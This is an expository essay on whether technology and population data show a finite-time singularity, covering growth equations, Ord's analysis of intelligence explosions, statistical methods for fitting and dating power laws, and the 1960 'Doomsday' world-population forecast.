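# Testing technology data for a finite-time singularity

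## What a finite-time singularity is and why it is sought in technology data

A finite-time singularity is a definite date at which the value of a mathematical model goes to infinity. Exponential growth has no singularity, because the quantity is still finite at every date however fast it doubles, but some faster growth laws do. Since 1960, physicists, economists and futurists have looked for those laws in records of population, economic output and technology, hoping to use the date at which the fitted curve goes to infinity as a rough estimate of when a great change will happen.

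*Can we model technological singularity as the phase transition?*, posted by Valentin2026 on the online forum LessWrong on 26 December 2020, compares a technological singularity to a change in the state of matter. Near the point where matter changes state, some measurable quantities grow as a power of the distance to that point and would be infinite at it. If a technological transition behaves the same way, with time in place of temperature, then knowledge, the level of technology and the interdependence of people who live far apart should grow along the same kind of curve beforehand. Anyone who could measure one of them could then work out the date of the transition. The post's first candidate for measurement was total computing power, human brains and machines combined. Finney (2001), in an email titled *Phase transitions and Singularities*, had already wondered whether human affairs might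 be passing from something like a solid to something like a liquid, but the 2020 post made the comparison into a claim that data could contradict.

A phase transition happens at a critical value of some parameter, usually temperature. Iron, for instance, loses its magnetism when it warms past its Curie point. As the temperature T nears the critical value T_c, the iron's susceptibility (the strength of its response to an outside magnetic field) follows

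Q ∝ (T − T_c)^α

and physicists call α the critical exponent. With α below zero, the formula goes to infinity at T_c. So does the correlation length, the distance over which one part of the material noticeably influences another, and this is what the author likened to the interdependence of distant people. The analogy is looser than it looks. Continuous transitions such as the one at the Curie point come with diverging quantities of this kind, but water in an ice tray passes abruptly from liquid to solid without them. And in a laboratory a physicist turns up the heat, whereas nobody has shown that the calendar plays the part of the thermostat in human history.

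Feedback gives a better reason to expect a divergence. In a sequel of 8 February 2021, *Singularity and phase transition 2*, the same author let N be the number of people and S the level of science. People multiply faster when science is more advanced, and science advances faster when there are more people to do it:

dN/dt = C₁NS and dS/dt = C₂SN

The right-hand sides differ only by a constant factor, so in the long run N and S grow in proportion to each other. This makes dN/dt proportional to N², whereas ordinary reproduction would make it proportional to N. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg reviewed the growth models that earlier writers had proposed and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce explosive growth.

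### From feedback to a date

Write x for the candidate quantity, whichever series is on trial. The general equation is

dx/dt = k x^(1+δ)

where k is a constant and δ, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size already reached. The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, equals k x^δ.

If δ = 0, the growth rate is always k. Separating the variables gives dx/x = k dt, and integrating from the start, where x = x₀, gives ln x − ln x₀ = kt. So x = x₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/k.

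With δ above zero, the same two steps end differently. Separation gives x^(−1−δ) dx = k dt, and integration gives

x^(−δ) = x₀^(−δ) − δkt

As x grows, the left-hand side shrinks. The right-hand side falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero, here at

t_c = 1 / (δ k x₀^δ)

But x^(−δ) can only reach zero if x goes to infinity, so t_c is the singularity time. In terms of the time that remains, the solution is

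x(t) = C / (t_c − t)^q, with q = 1/δ and C = (q/k)^q

This is a power-law divergence, and its growth rate, q/(t_c − t), rises without limit as t approaches t_c. The people-and-science model has δ = 1, so q = 1 and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that 1/x falls linearly with time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the same expression for t_c in a model of AI capability, where it is the latest possible singularity date for any process whose feedback is at least this strong.

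Since k x₀^δ is the initial growth rate, the formula for t_c simplifies to 1/(δ × initial growth rate). For example, two series could both start at 100 and initially grow at 5 per cent a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically with δ = 1. The hyperbola has t_c = 1/0.05 = 20 years, and x = 2,000/(20 − t).

| Year | Exponential | Time to its next doubling | Hyperbola | Time to its next doubling |
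|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.9 years | 100 | 10 years |
| 5 | 128 | 13.9 years | 133 | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 165 | 13.9 years | 200 | 5 years |
| 15 | 212 | 13.9 years | 400 | 2.5 years |
| 19 | 259 | 13.9 years | 2,000 | 6 months |
| 19.9 | 270 | 13.9 years | 20,000 | 18 days |

Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. After five years, though, the two series differ by less than 4 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. The date t_c is also very sensitive to the exponent δ. With the same starting value and initial growth rate, t_c would be 40 years for δ = 0.5 and 200 years for δ = 0.1.

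### Faster than exponential, and still finite

Within the family k x^(1+δ) there is no middle ground. Growth is exponential or slower, or else it has a singularity, so a researcher who fits only this family turns every lasting rise in the growth rate into a date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, shows how much of this comes from the choice of formula. (Ord uses "hyperbola" for every δ above zero, not just for δ = 1.)

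Let dx/dt = f(x), where f is any positive function. Climbing a small step dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb from x₀ to infinity is the sum over all the steps:

t_c = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the quantity goes to infinity at that time; otherwise it never does. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition, and mathematicians call it the Osgood condition. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) describes it as a well-known result that is both necessary and sufficient for blow-up in an ordinary differential equation. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) applies the same integral to equations with random noise. Substituting f(x) = k x^(1+δ) into the integral gives the t_c found above.

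If f(x) = x log x, the growth rate is log x, which keeps rising, so x eventually exceeds every exponential. But the integral of 1/(x log x) is log(log x), which grows without bound, so the blow-up condition fails. Setting y = log x gives dy/dt = (dx/dt)/x = log x = y, so y grows exponentially and x is an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. Multiplying x log x by a constant adjusts the growth rate. If x starts at 100 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year, it reaches about 306 after twenty years, by which time the hyperbola in the table has already diverged. After a hundred years, x is about 840,000, compared with 14,800 for the plain exponential.

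Growth at the rate f(x) = x log x stays finite at all times, but squaring the logarithm, so that f(x) = x (log x)², is enough to produce a finite-time singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil favored the slower rate. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as n log n, and he thought infinite information too unlikely to justify anything faster.

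A series can grow faster than exponentially without approaching a singularity, even if the data are excellent. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. This looks explosive, but if the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is always finite. A deeper problem is that the blow-up condition depends on f all the way up to infinity. Strong feedback at high levels can make up for weak feedback at lower levels, or the reverse. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless the form of f is assumed beforehand. An estimate of δ above zero still provides limited evidence for a singularity.

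His other argument is that feedback takes time. A differential equation treats it as instantaneous, but an AI system that designs its successor may need months or years. If growth instead comes in yearly rounds, each of which adds f(x) to x, then with f(x) = x² and a starting value of 2, x grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over four years. Every later value is also finite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. With the same starting value, the solution to the corresponding differential equation, dx/dt = x², reaches infinity after six months.

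A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The generation time, Ord's name for the duration of one round, has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the durations to have a finite sum. Halving it each round is enough. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which machines take over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. Durations that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, so they produce no singularity, however large the gain per round. If the durations shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even a gain that dwindles as 1/n per round is enough to produce one.

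Ord's proof of this is a few lines long and hard to fault. Whether real feedback loops have a shortest duration is a judgement about engineering, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that their durations can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process takes decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system better at research. If he is right, runaway growth normally takes the form of a double exponential or one of its relatives, even though these look like unusual cases in the continuous equations.

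### What the singularity time means

Ord doubts that anyone in this field expects a real infinity. In physics, too, only the formula reaches infinity. The correlation length in a lump of iron cannot exceed the size of the lump, so the measured curve has a rounded peak. Growth series depart from the hyperbola for similar reasons. Suppose the hyperbola in the table describes something that cannot double in less than a year. It leaves the curve at year 18, with a value of 1,000. If it then doubles every year, it reaches 4,000 at year 20, when the hyperbola would become infinite, and continues doubling at the same rate. Ord sketches a similar course for AI, in which growth rates rise for a while, growth becomes a faster but steady exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and then a plateau follows.

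Some growth theorists reject every equation with δ above zero because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg answers that a model need not hold for all time to be useful, and that infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity merely mark where those theories stop applying. This seems right, but it makes t_c only the latest time by which the fitted law must break down, and the law may break down long before then. The physicists Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, go further and treat such a point as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. That is an additional empirical claim, and it does not follow from the algebra, since a series can also depart from its curve gradually.

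The transition of interest may come before or after t_c. According to Valentin2026, if the data pointed to a singularity in 2030, human-level AI would probably arrive earlier, because its arrival would speed progress up without making it infinite. A decisive invention could also come late, even with all the conditions for it in place, just as clean water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a first crystal forms. The people-and-science model of *Singularity and phase transition 2* also allows the timing to differ. In that model, population growth ends when the growth rate reaches a physiological limit, while machine intelligence appears when science reaches some threshold, and nothing in the equations requires the two to coincide.

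An infinite value is harmless for some quantities. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, which is how long a machine runs on average before it makes a mistake. When the machine stops making mistakes, this measure becomes infinite, but the machine's success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Switching to a measure with an upper limit, such as the success rate, therefore removes the singularity, while taking the logarithm of the series does not.

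Valentin2026 acknowledged two weaknesses in the proposal. Knowledge and technology have no agreed unit, so an investigator can invent any number of measures, each with a limited record, and pick one that happens to follow a power law. Even a sensible measure may saturate soon after the fit, as world population did. It had followed a hyperbola well enough for a 1960 paper to put the divergence in 2026, but it left the curve within about a decade. Valentin2026 concluded that a candidate quantity will very likely stop following its power law before the transition, and that the predicted date may still have the right order of magnitude. The second conclusion has less support, because it rests on comparing the 1960 paper's date with other people's guesses, from 2030 to 2100, about an event that had not happened.

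The sequel lists five things that one might count, including the number of scientists plus the computing power used for science, published papers plus code, and all available data. For three of the five, Valentin2026 wrote "No idea" in place of a data source. Valentin2026 also conceded that one can connect only ten or twenty scattered points however one likes, and that a series both easy to measure and clean enough to settle the matter was not very likely to turn up. An account called "just learning", apparently the same person's, later fitted a hyperbola to the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, then added a note that another reader had found a big error in the post.

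## How to fit a power-law divergence and date it

A power-law divergence has three unknowns: the scale C, the divergence exponent q and the singularity time t_c. A curve-fitting program will return values for all three from almost any rising series, even an exponential one, which has no singularity. Most of the work is therefore checking how much those values can change, or how different a curve can be used instead, before the fit becomes noticeably worse.

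The steps should follow a fixed order, because every choice an analyst makes after seeing the date is a chance to move it. The analyst first chooses the candidate quantity and the start and end of the record, then an error model, which is an assumption about how the measurements scatter around the true curve. The analyst next fits the power law and its rivals to the same points, using the same measure of error, and works out which values of t_c fit tolerably well. The last steps are to compare the curves and then check them against later observations not used in the fit.

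When a quantity grows a hundredfold, its errors are usually modelled as proportional, with early and late values each off by, say, 10 per cent. Least squares on the raw values then gives the last few points nearly all the influence, because a 10 per cent error on a value of 1,000 adds 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares as the same percentage error on a value of 10. Fitting the logarithms weights all the points equally. Either choice can be defended, but every curve has to be fitted the same way. The LessWrong user gjm showed in *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than* that just learning, in a 2025 post, had mistakenly fitted the hyperbola to raw values and the exponential to logarithms.

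Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, had a similar difficulty with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the raw task lengths, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the task lengths, and Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable.

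### Three quick plots

Before fitting anything, an analyst can plot the data in three ways. A made-up series shows how noise affects each plot. It has twelve evenly spaced measurements over 20 years and follows a power law with q = 3 that diverges at year 25. Its growth rate rises from 12 per cent a year at the start to 20 per cent in the middle and 60 per cent at the end. Each measurement has a log-scatter σ of 0.5, so it is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

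On a plot of log x against time, an exponential is a straight line and a power-law divergence bends upwards. Errors proportional to x are the same size everywhere on this plot, which makes a bend fairly easy to judge. But a double exponential also bends upwards, and so does a series whose growth rate jumped once and then stayed constant.

If growth is hyperbolic, a plot of 1/x against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t_c. For any other exponent q, the plot must use x^(−1/q), which requires knowing q. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) recommends the reciprocal plot as a check because it exposes curves that resemble a hyperbola on an ordinary graph. For example, if the growth rate is a + bx, where a is constant and bx is feedback, x still goes to infinity at a definite date, but 1/x does not fall in a straight line.

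However, a proportional error of σ in x becomes an error of σ/x in 1/x. The early points, which are often the worst measured, therefore scatter widely, while the late points lie so close to the axis that they are hard to read. An exponential can also look like a hyperbola on this plot. Its reciprocal never reaches zero, but a straight line drawn along a short stretch of the curve does so after a further 1/g years, where g is the growth rate. At 5 per cent growth a year, the line always gives a singularity 20 years ahead, whichever decade the analyst looks at.

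The remaining plot sets the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of x. Since the growth rate is k x^δ, the points should lie on a line whose slope is the feedback exponent δ. A level line means exponential growth, and the analyst need not guess q or t_c. Noise distorts this plot the most. Each growth rate is the difference between successive logarithms of x divided by the time between them, so it combines the errors of two measurements. In the middle of the made-up series, the true logarithm rises by 0.36 from one measurement to the next, while the typical error in the difference is 0.71. About three in ten of the measured growth rates there would be negative. These have no logarithm, and leaving them out makes the slow stretches look faster than they were. Measuring more often makes each growth rate less accurate, because the true change between measurements shrinks while the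 errors stay the same size.

Each measurement also affects both axes of the plot. A value that is too high by chance makes the growth before it look too fast and the growth after it look too slow. Plotting growth rates against the value at the start of each interval therefore tends to bias the slope downwards, which can hide a divergence. Using the value at the end tends to bias it upwards and can produce a false divergence. Plotting against the average of the two logarithms removes most of this bias, although errors in the level still flatten the slope towards zero.

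### The exponential as a limiting case

It is tempting to treat the exponential and the power law as two separate theories and ask which fits better. But one contains the other. A power law that starts from x₀ with an initial growth rate g can be written

x(t) = x₀ (1 − gt/q)^(−q), with t_c = q/g

and as q grows without limit, the right-hand side tends to x₀e^(gt). The exponential is the power law whose singularity lies infinitely far away.

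The power law quickly approaches an exponential as q increases. For a series that starts at 100 and grows at first by 5 per cent a year, the value after ten years is 200 with q = 1, 167.0 with q = 10, 165.1 with q = 100 and 164.9 for the exponential itself. The singularity is 20, 200 and 2,000 years away for the three power laws, and the exponential never reaches one. After a decade, the last two curves are too close to distinguish with any realistic data, so a program that searches for the best q could report either.

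So the question to put to the series is whether δ = 1/q differs from zero. Unlike q, δ passes smoothly through the exponential: it is positive for a divergence, zero for an exponential and negative for growth that is slowing down in relative terms. Measured from the middle of the record, t_mid, where the growth rate is g, the singularity time is

t_c = t_mid + 1/(δg)

Suppose that g is 10 per cent a year and the fit gives δ = 0.3, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. Then t_c is 33 years after the middle of the record, with an interval from 20 to 100 years. This interval is badly lopsided even though the one for δ is symmetrical. If somewhat more noise widened the interval for δ to run from −0.1 to 0.7, the earliest date would be about 14 years after the middle and there would be no latest date. Whenever the interval for δ includes zero, the interval for t_c runs to infinity. A forecaster who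 quotes t_c "plus or minus ten years" is therefore assuming that the exponential is false, and that assumption needs evidence.

### The ridge between date and exponent

Even if growth really is a power law, q and t_c are hard to estimate together. At the middle of the record a power law has a growth rate of q/(t_c − t_mid). To imitate an exponential of rate g, it only has to match that rate, which gives

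q ≈ g(t_c − t_mid)

Any date will do, provided that the exponent changes with it. On a map of how well each pair of values fits, the good pairs form a long, nearly level ridge. What separates one pair from another is the curvature. With s for the time since t_mid, the power law expands to

log x = constant + gs + g²s²/(2q) + smaller terms

and only the squared term and those after it depend on q once g is fixed. Take a pure exponential of 5 per cent a year, observed for 20 years. An analyst who decides beforehand that the singularity lies 30 years after the middle of the record will find q near 1.5, and one who prefers 100 years will find q near 5. At the ends of the record, the squared term for q = 1.5 amounts to 8 per cent of x, and a small adjustment of the level absorbs part of that.

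Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, called such free fits "highly degenerate" and fixed t_c in advance. Fixing t_c produces a stable exponent, but that exponent is not independent evidence for the date.

The ridge is plainly visible in just learning's post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, which listed the best singularity time for each of five exponents. They run from 6 November 2025 for q = 1, through 6 May 2026, 15 November 2026 and 29 May 2027, to 11 December 2027 for q = 5. Each extra unit of q moves the date by 181 to 196 days. A commenter fitted an exponential to the same raw values and found a growth rate of 1.84 a year, for which the ridge formula predicts steps of 1/1.84 years, or 198 days. (The t_mid that these dates imply is in spring 2025, near the end of the record rather than its middle,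 because a fit to raw values leans on the latest and largest points.)

According to the post, the fit kept improving until q reached 40, which on the same ridge means a singularity in about 2046. The post used q = 3 instead, partly by analogy with physics, where critical exponents are usually of order one, and that choice led to its date of November 2026.

### Profiling the singularity time

Least squares returns the single best date. A profile likelihood shows how much worse the other dates are, and for a power law it takes very little extra work. Once t_c is fixed, log x is a straight-line function of log(t_c − t) with slope −q, so an ordinary linear regression finds the best q and C. The analyst repeats this for every candidate date and records the sum of squared errors, SSE. If the errors in the logarithms are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of each date relative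 to the best one is

R(t_c) = (SSE_min / SSE(t_c))^(n/2)

where n is the number of points. Every date with R above some cut-off belongs to the interval. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, use a cut-off of 0.05, following a suggestion by the statistician Ronald Fisher that values more than fifteen times less likely than the best one are implausible. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent confidence interval puts the cut-off at 0.15.

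As t_c moves into the distant future, R approaches the relative likelihood of the exponential. If that value is above the cut-off, the interval for t_c has no upper limit, which leads to the same conclusion as an interval for δ that contains zero. A grid search may then stop at the latest date on the grid, as it did in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*.

Filimonov and colleagues applied the method to stock-market bubbles, using a power law with added oscillations that speed up towards t_c. Their main example is 180 days of the Shanghai Composite index up to 12 June 2015, when the market peaked. The least-squares fit put t_c in early July, with a sum of squares of 0.0597, but there was a second minimum at 18 June with 0.0604. The June date had a relative likelihood of 0.64, so the data didn't justify discarding it, but a least-squares program would have reported only the July date.

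An ordinary profile sets the other parameters to their best values at each date and then treats them as known, which can make t_c look better determined than it is. Filimonov and colleagues therefore multiplied the likelihood by a correction for the uncertainty of those parameters. This reversed the ranking, making 18 June the best date and giving the July date a relative likelihood of 0.91. The intervals hardly changed, here or in many of their other cases. The simple profile is therefore probably good enough for finding the range of possible dates, but neither version is good enough for choosing between two peaks of nearly equal height.

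They also avoid the usual interval of the best estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because it assumes a likelihood with one symmetrical peak, and theirs had two peaks.

A Bayesian analyst would average over all values of the other parameters, weighted by a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came in. Filimonov and colleagues avoid this because they have no agreed prior. Choosing one for a singularity time is unusually awkward because the likelihood levels off at the exponential's value for distant dates instead of falling to zero. If every future date is equally plausible beforehand, the total probability is infinite and the calculation has no answer. Cutting the prior off at 2100 or 2200 gives an answer, but unless the curvature is strong, the cut-off largely determines the average date.

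Placing the prior on δ instead solves the technical problem. A bell curve centred on zero, for example, treats acceleration and slowing as equally likely at the outset and makes very distant dates less probable. Some analysts would add a lump of probability at δ = 0 to allow for exactly exponential growth. The result still depends on the width of the bell curve, so a careful Bayesian reports results for several widths.

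### How much data the test needs

The squared term in the expansion of log x also shows how long and how clean a record must be. Let T be the length of the record and U = gT, the growth rate at mid-record multiplied by the length. U is roughly the number of e-folds, or multiplications by 2.718, that the series contains. The squared term is then

(U²/2q) × (s/T)²

and the test amounts to asking whether its coefficient, U²/2q, is distinguishable from zero. The standard error of a regression coefficient is σ divided by the square root of a sum that measures how widely its variable is spread. For (s/T)² at n evenly spaced points this sum is about n/180, so the standard error is about 13.4σ/√n. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the expected curvature statistic:

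U²√n / (26.8 q σ)

The test excludes an exponential at the usual 5 per cent level when the statistic exceeds 1.96. For the made-up series, U = 0.2 × 20 = 4, n = 12, σ = 0.5 and q = 3, and the formula gives 1.4. This is below 1.96, so on average the test would fail to exclude an exponential.

The formula slightly underestimates the expected statistic here, for two reasons. First, there are measurements at the very ends of the record, where the curvature is most visible, and these raise the statistic to 1.6. Second, the singularity is only five years past the last point, so the terms that the expansion left out are no longer small, and including them raises the statistic to 2.1. The chance of excluding an exponential is then 56 per cent if σ is known in advance, and just under half if the analyst estimates σ from the same twelve points, even though the growth rate has risen fivefold and the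 singularity is so close.

Less dramatic cases are harder to distinguish from an exponential. The table gives the chance of excluding an exponential with twelve measurements, U = 4 and a known σ. The calculation includes all the omitted terms. The test would reject a true exponential 5 per cent of the time, so a figure of 8 per cent means the test is nearly useless.

| q | Time from the last point to t_c | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.1 |
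|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a quarter of the record's length | 56% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | three-quarters of its length | 18% | 56% | over 99% |
| 10 | twice its length | 8% | 17% | 69% |

Growth affects the statistic far more than the number of measurements does. Doubling U quadruples the statistic, while doubling n multiplies it by only 1.4. However, U must stay below 2q because the record has to end before the singularity. For a hyperbola with q = 1, that limit is two mid-record e-folds, and U approaches it only when the record ends close to t_c.

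If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the statistic is also normally distributed, so these percentages can be calculated without simulation. Real errors seldom meet these conditions. A census that misses part of a population is often followed by one that misses the same part, and a boom or a war can keep a series off its trend for years. Such errors are autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles the one before, and a formula that ignores this treats repeated effects of the same cause as separate evidence.

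Suppose that each error in the made-up series includes half of the previous error. The true standard error of the curvature is then 25 per cent larger than the formula's, and the expected statistic drops from 2.1 to 1.7. A test that ignored the correlation would wrongly reject a true exponential 12 per cent of the time. In a long series with the same correlation, the true standard error is 73 per cent larger than the formula's, and the test would wrongly reject 26 per cent of the time. Interpolated values are an extreme case, since they add to n without adding information.

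Filimonov and colleagues also assume independent errors, but the price model they start from makes the logarithm of the price a random walk, so departures from the trend persist. Their intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The best remedy is to simulate several thousand exponential series with the same dates, scatter and autocorrelation as the real one, and put each through the whole procedure, including any search for a good starting year. The false-alarm rate is the share of simulated series that yield a singularity at least as convincing as the one in the real data.

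### Comparing the curves

Many published fits are judged by R², the share of the variation in a series that a curve accounts for. R² is a poor guide here because almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation in a rising series. If the made-up series had no noise, an exponential fitted to its logarithms would still reach an R² of 0.95, despite the fivefold rise in the growth rate. METR's exponential has an R² of 0.98, yet Ge and colleagues could draw a plausible S-curve through the same points.

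Information criteria do better because they compare curves and penalize extra parameters. With n points, p parameters and normally distributed errors, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n log(SSE/n) + 2p, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2p with p log n. Under either criterion, the curve with the lower score is preferred. The power law has one more parameter than the exponential, so it has the lower AIC once the curvature statistic exceeds about 1.4 in either direction, which happens by chance in about 16 per cent of truly exponential series. With twelve points, the threshold for BIC is about 1.6. Both criteria are more lenient than the 5 per cent test and, like it, assume independent errors.

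Cross-validation fits the curve to some of the points and measures how well it predicts the rest. Estimating a singularity time requires extrapolation, so the analyst should fit the first part of the record, predict the next point, add that point to the fit and repeat. Leaving out points at random mostly tests interpolation, because a missing point in the middle has neighbours on both sides and every reasonable curve passes close to it.

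These methods can only compare curves that the analyst has tried. A bend in the plot of log x rules out a single exponential, but a divergence is only one of several remaining explanations. The next table compares four curves fitted in log space to the made-up series, again without noise. The misfit is the typical error in log x, so 0.05 means an error of about 5 per cent in x.

| Curve | Parameters | Misfit | Value at year 25, as a multiple of the value at year 20 |
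|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, q = 3 | 3 | 0 | infinite |
| Double exponential | 3 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 4 | 0.08 | 7 |
| One exponential | 2 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

With σ = 0.5, the top three curves would be indistinguishable. Even with σ = 0.1, twelve points would usually be too few to separate the power law from the double exponential, and AIC and BIC would not help because these two curves have the same number of parameters. Their forecasts for year 25 still differ greatly.

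A broken exponential belongs among the rival models because growth rates often change abruptly, for instance when a new technology takes over. In the table, the break falls about two-thirds of the way through the record. Letting the analyst choose the break date adds flexibility, so the usual one-parameter penalty is too small, and simulation is again the safer way to set the threshold.

The double exponential is a stronger alternative because the same kind of feedback can produce it. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou studied price records from seven countries that an earlier group had described with double exponentials. In their model, people expect prices to rise faster after prices have risen fast. This feedback leads to a singularity in continuous time, but to a double exponential if people revise their expectations at fixed intervals.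 Sornette and colleagues call the two kinds of growth "essentially undistinguishable" until the time left before t_c is about as short as one interval. They prefer the singular curve partly because it gives the inflation a definite end, which is convenient for forecasting but doesn't make the curve more likely to be true.

S-curves belong on the list because they, by contrast, allow growth to stop. The growth rate of a plain S-curve that rises from zero only falls, so such a curve cannot explain a real upward bend in log x. But an S-curve added to a constant can bend upwards at first, and so can a succession of S-curves. Ge and colleagues multiply one S-curve for the basic ability of AI models by another for the gain from training them to reason step by step. As one levels off the next takes over, and the product can look exponential until the supply of new technologies runs out. In his reply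 to just learning, gjm found that a double exponential and a shifted S-curve both seemed to fit the METR data about as well as the exponential did, though the double exponential predicted much faster future growth than the exponential and the shifted S-curve predicted much slower growth.

Some rival models also have singularities, but at different dates. A curve with growth rate a + bx starts out exponential and later turns hyperbolic, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits such a curve to world population from 10,000 BCE to 1700. An analyst who fitted a pure power law to such growth would mistake the early exponential stretch for a high q and put the singularity too late. Ord also lists feedback of the form x(log x)², which makes x grow as e^(1/(t_c − t)), and feedback of the form e^x, which makes x grow as −log(t_c − t) and stay modest until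 just before it diverges. Even if a singularity is coming, a t_c estimated from a power law therefore depends on the power law being the right model.

### Waiting for more data

Curves that fit past data about equally well can differ sharply in the near future, so waiting a short time for new data may help more than refining the statistics. Suppose we fit an exponential to the made-up series and then take one more measurement, at year 22. If the power law still holds, the new value will be about six times higher than the exponential predicts. The gap is three standard errors, allowing for noise in the new measurement and uncertainty in the extrapolated line, whereas the original twelve points together gave 2.1.

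Holding back part of an existing record is a weaker substitute. If the analyst holds back the last three of the twelve points, the remaining nine cover less time and miss the fastest growth. U falls from 4 to about 2.5, and the short formula for the curvature statistic gives less than 0.5 instead of 1.4. The analyst has also usually seen the late points already, and may have chosen a power law because of them.

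An out-of-sample test only works if the analyst keeps the original fit unchanged. Suppose the data follow a plain exponential with growth rate g, and the analyst holds q fixed and refits the power law every year to the latest 20 years of data. Each fit will put the singularity q/g years after the middle of that 20-year window. The fits will all look equally good, but the predicted date will move one year later every year.

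## World population and the forecast for 13 November 2026

World population has a longer record than any other candidate quantity, and the date predicted for its singularity has already passed. On 4 November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published *Doomsday* in *Science* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). They fitted an equation to about two thousand years of population estimates, found that it went to infinity late in 2026, and named the day as Friday 13 November. A month before that date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the real population at about 8.3 billion.

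### A coalition against nature

Biologists often assume that a population's growth rate falls as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and are easier for predators to find. This assumption leads to an S-curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. The growth rate should therefore rise with the number of people, N:

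(dN/dt)/N = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the general feedback equation with δ = 1/k, so k is the divergence exponent q. Coalitions play the same role here as science in the people-and-science model. The economist Michael Kremer later built a related model in which a larger population produces more inventions.

The three authors searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. (A note adds that the calculations left out the year 1958.) Least squares gave

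N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with stated errors of 0.14 × 10¹¹ for the scale, 0.009 for the exponent and 5.5 years for the singularity time. The root mean square deviation of the points from the curve was about 7 per cent. With an exponent so close to 1, growth is all but hyperbolic. (The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time that remains, but its general formula gives 0.50.)

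An error of 5.5 years is too large to justify naming a specific day, so the choice of a Friday was at least partly a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The fit still deserves to be taken seriously. The growth rate in the equation rises almost thirtyfold, from 0.05 per cent a year at the start of the record to 1.4 per cent in 1958, and no single exponential comes close to matching that. However, the paper did not fit any other super-exponential curve for comparison.

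The date is also less certain than its stated error implies. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, lets readers try a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. With a suitable scale, that curve stays within about 7 per cent of the original from the year 0 to 1900, but is 23 per cent below it by 1958. The choice of 2026 over 2100 therefore depended almost entirely on the last few decades of data.

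Newer data still give a similar date. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that the 1960 model agrees extraordinarily well with the record from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. The equation seems to have described several centuries correctly, and poor curve-fitting does not seem to explain its failure.

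Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, with their formula and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this assumes that Charlemagne already had the formula. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay on the forecast that the economist Javier Birchenall published in *Science* in October 2026. Birchenall imagines an observer in 200 BCE who, by extrapolating Neolithic growth, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

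### Letters to the editor

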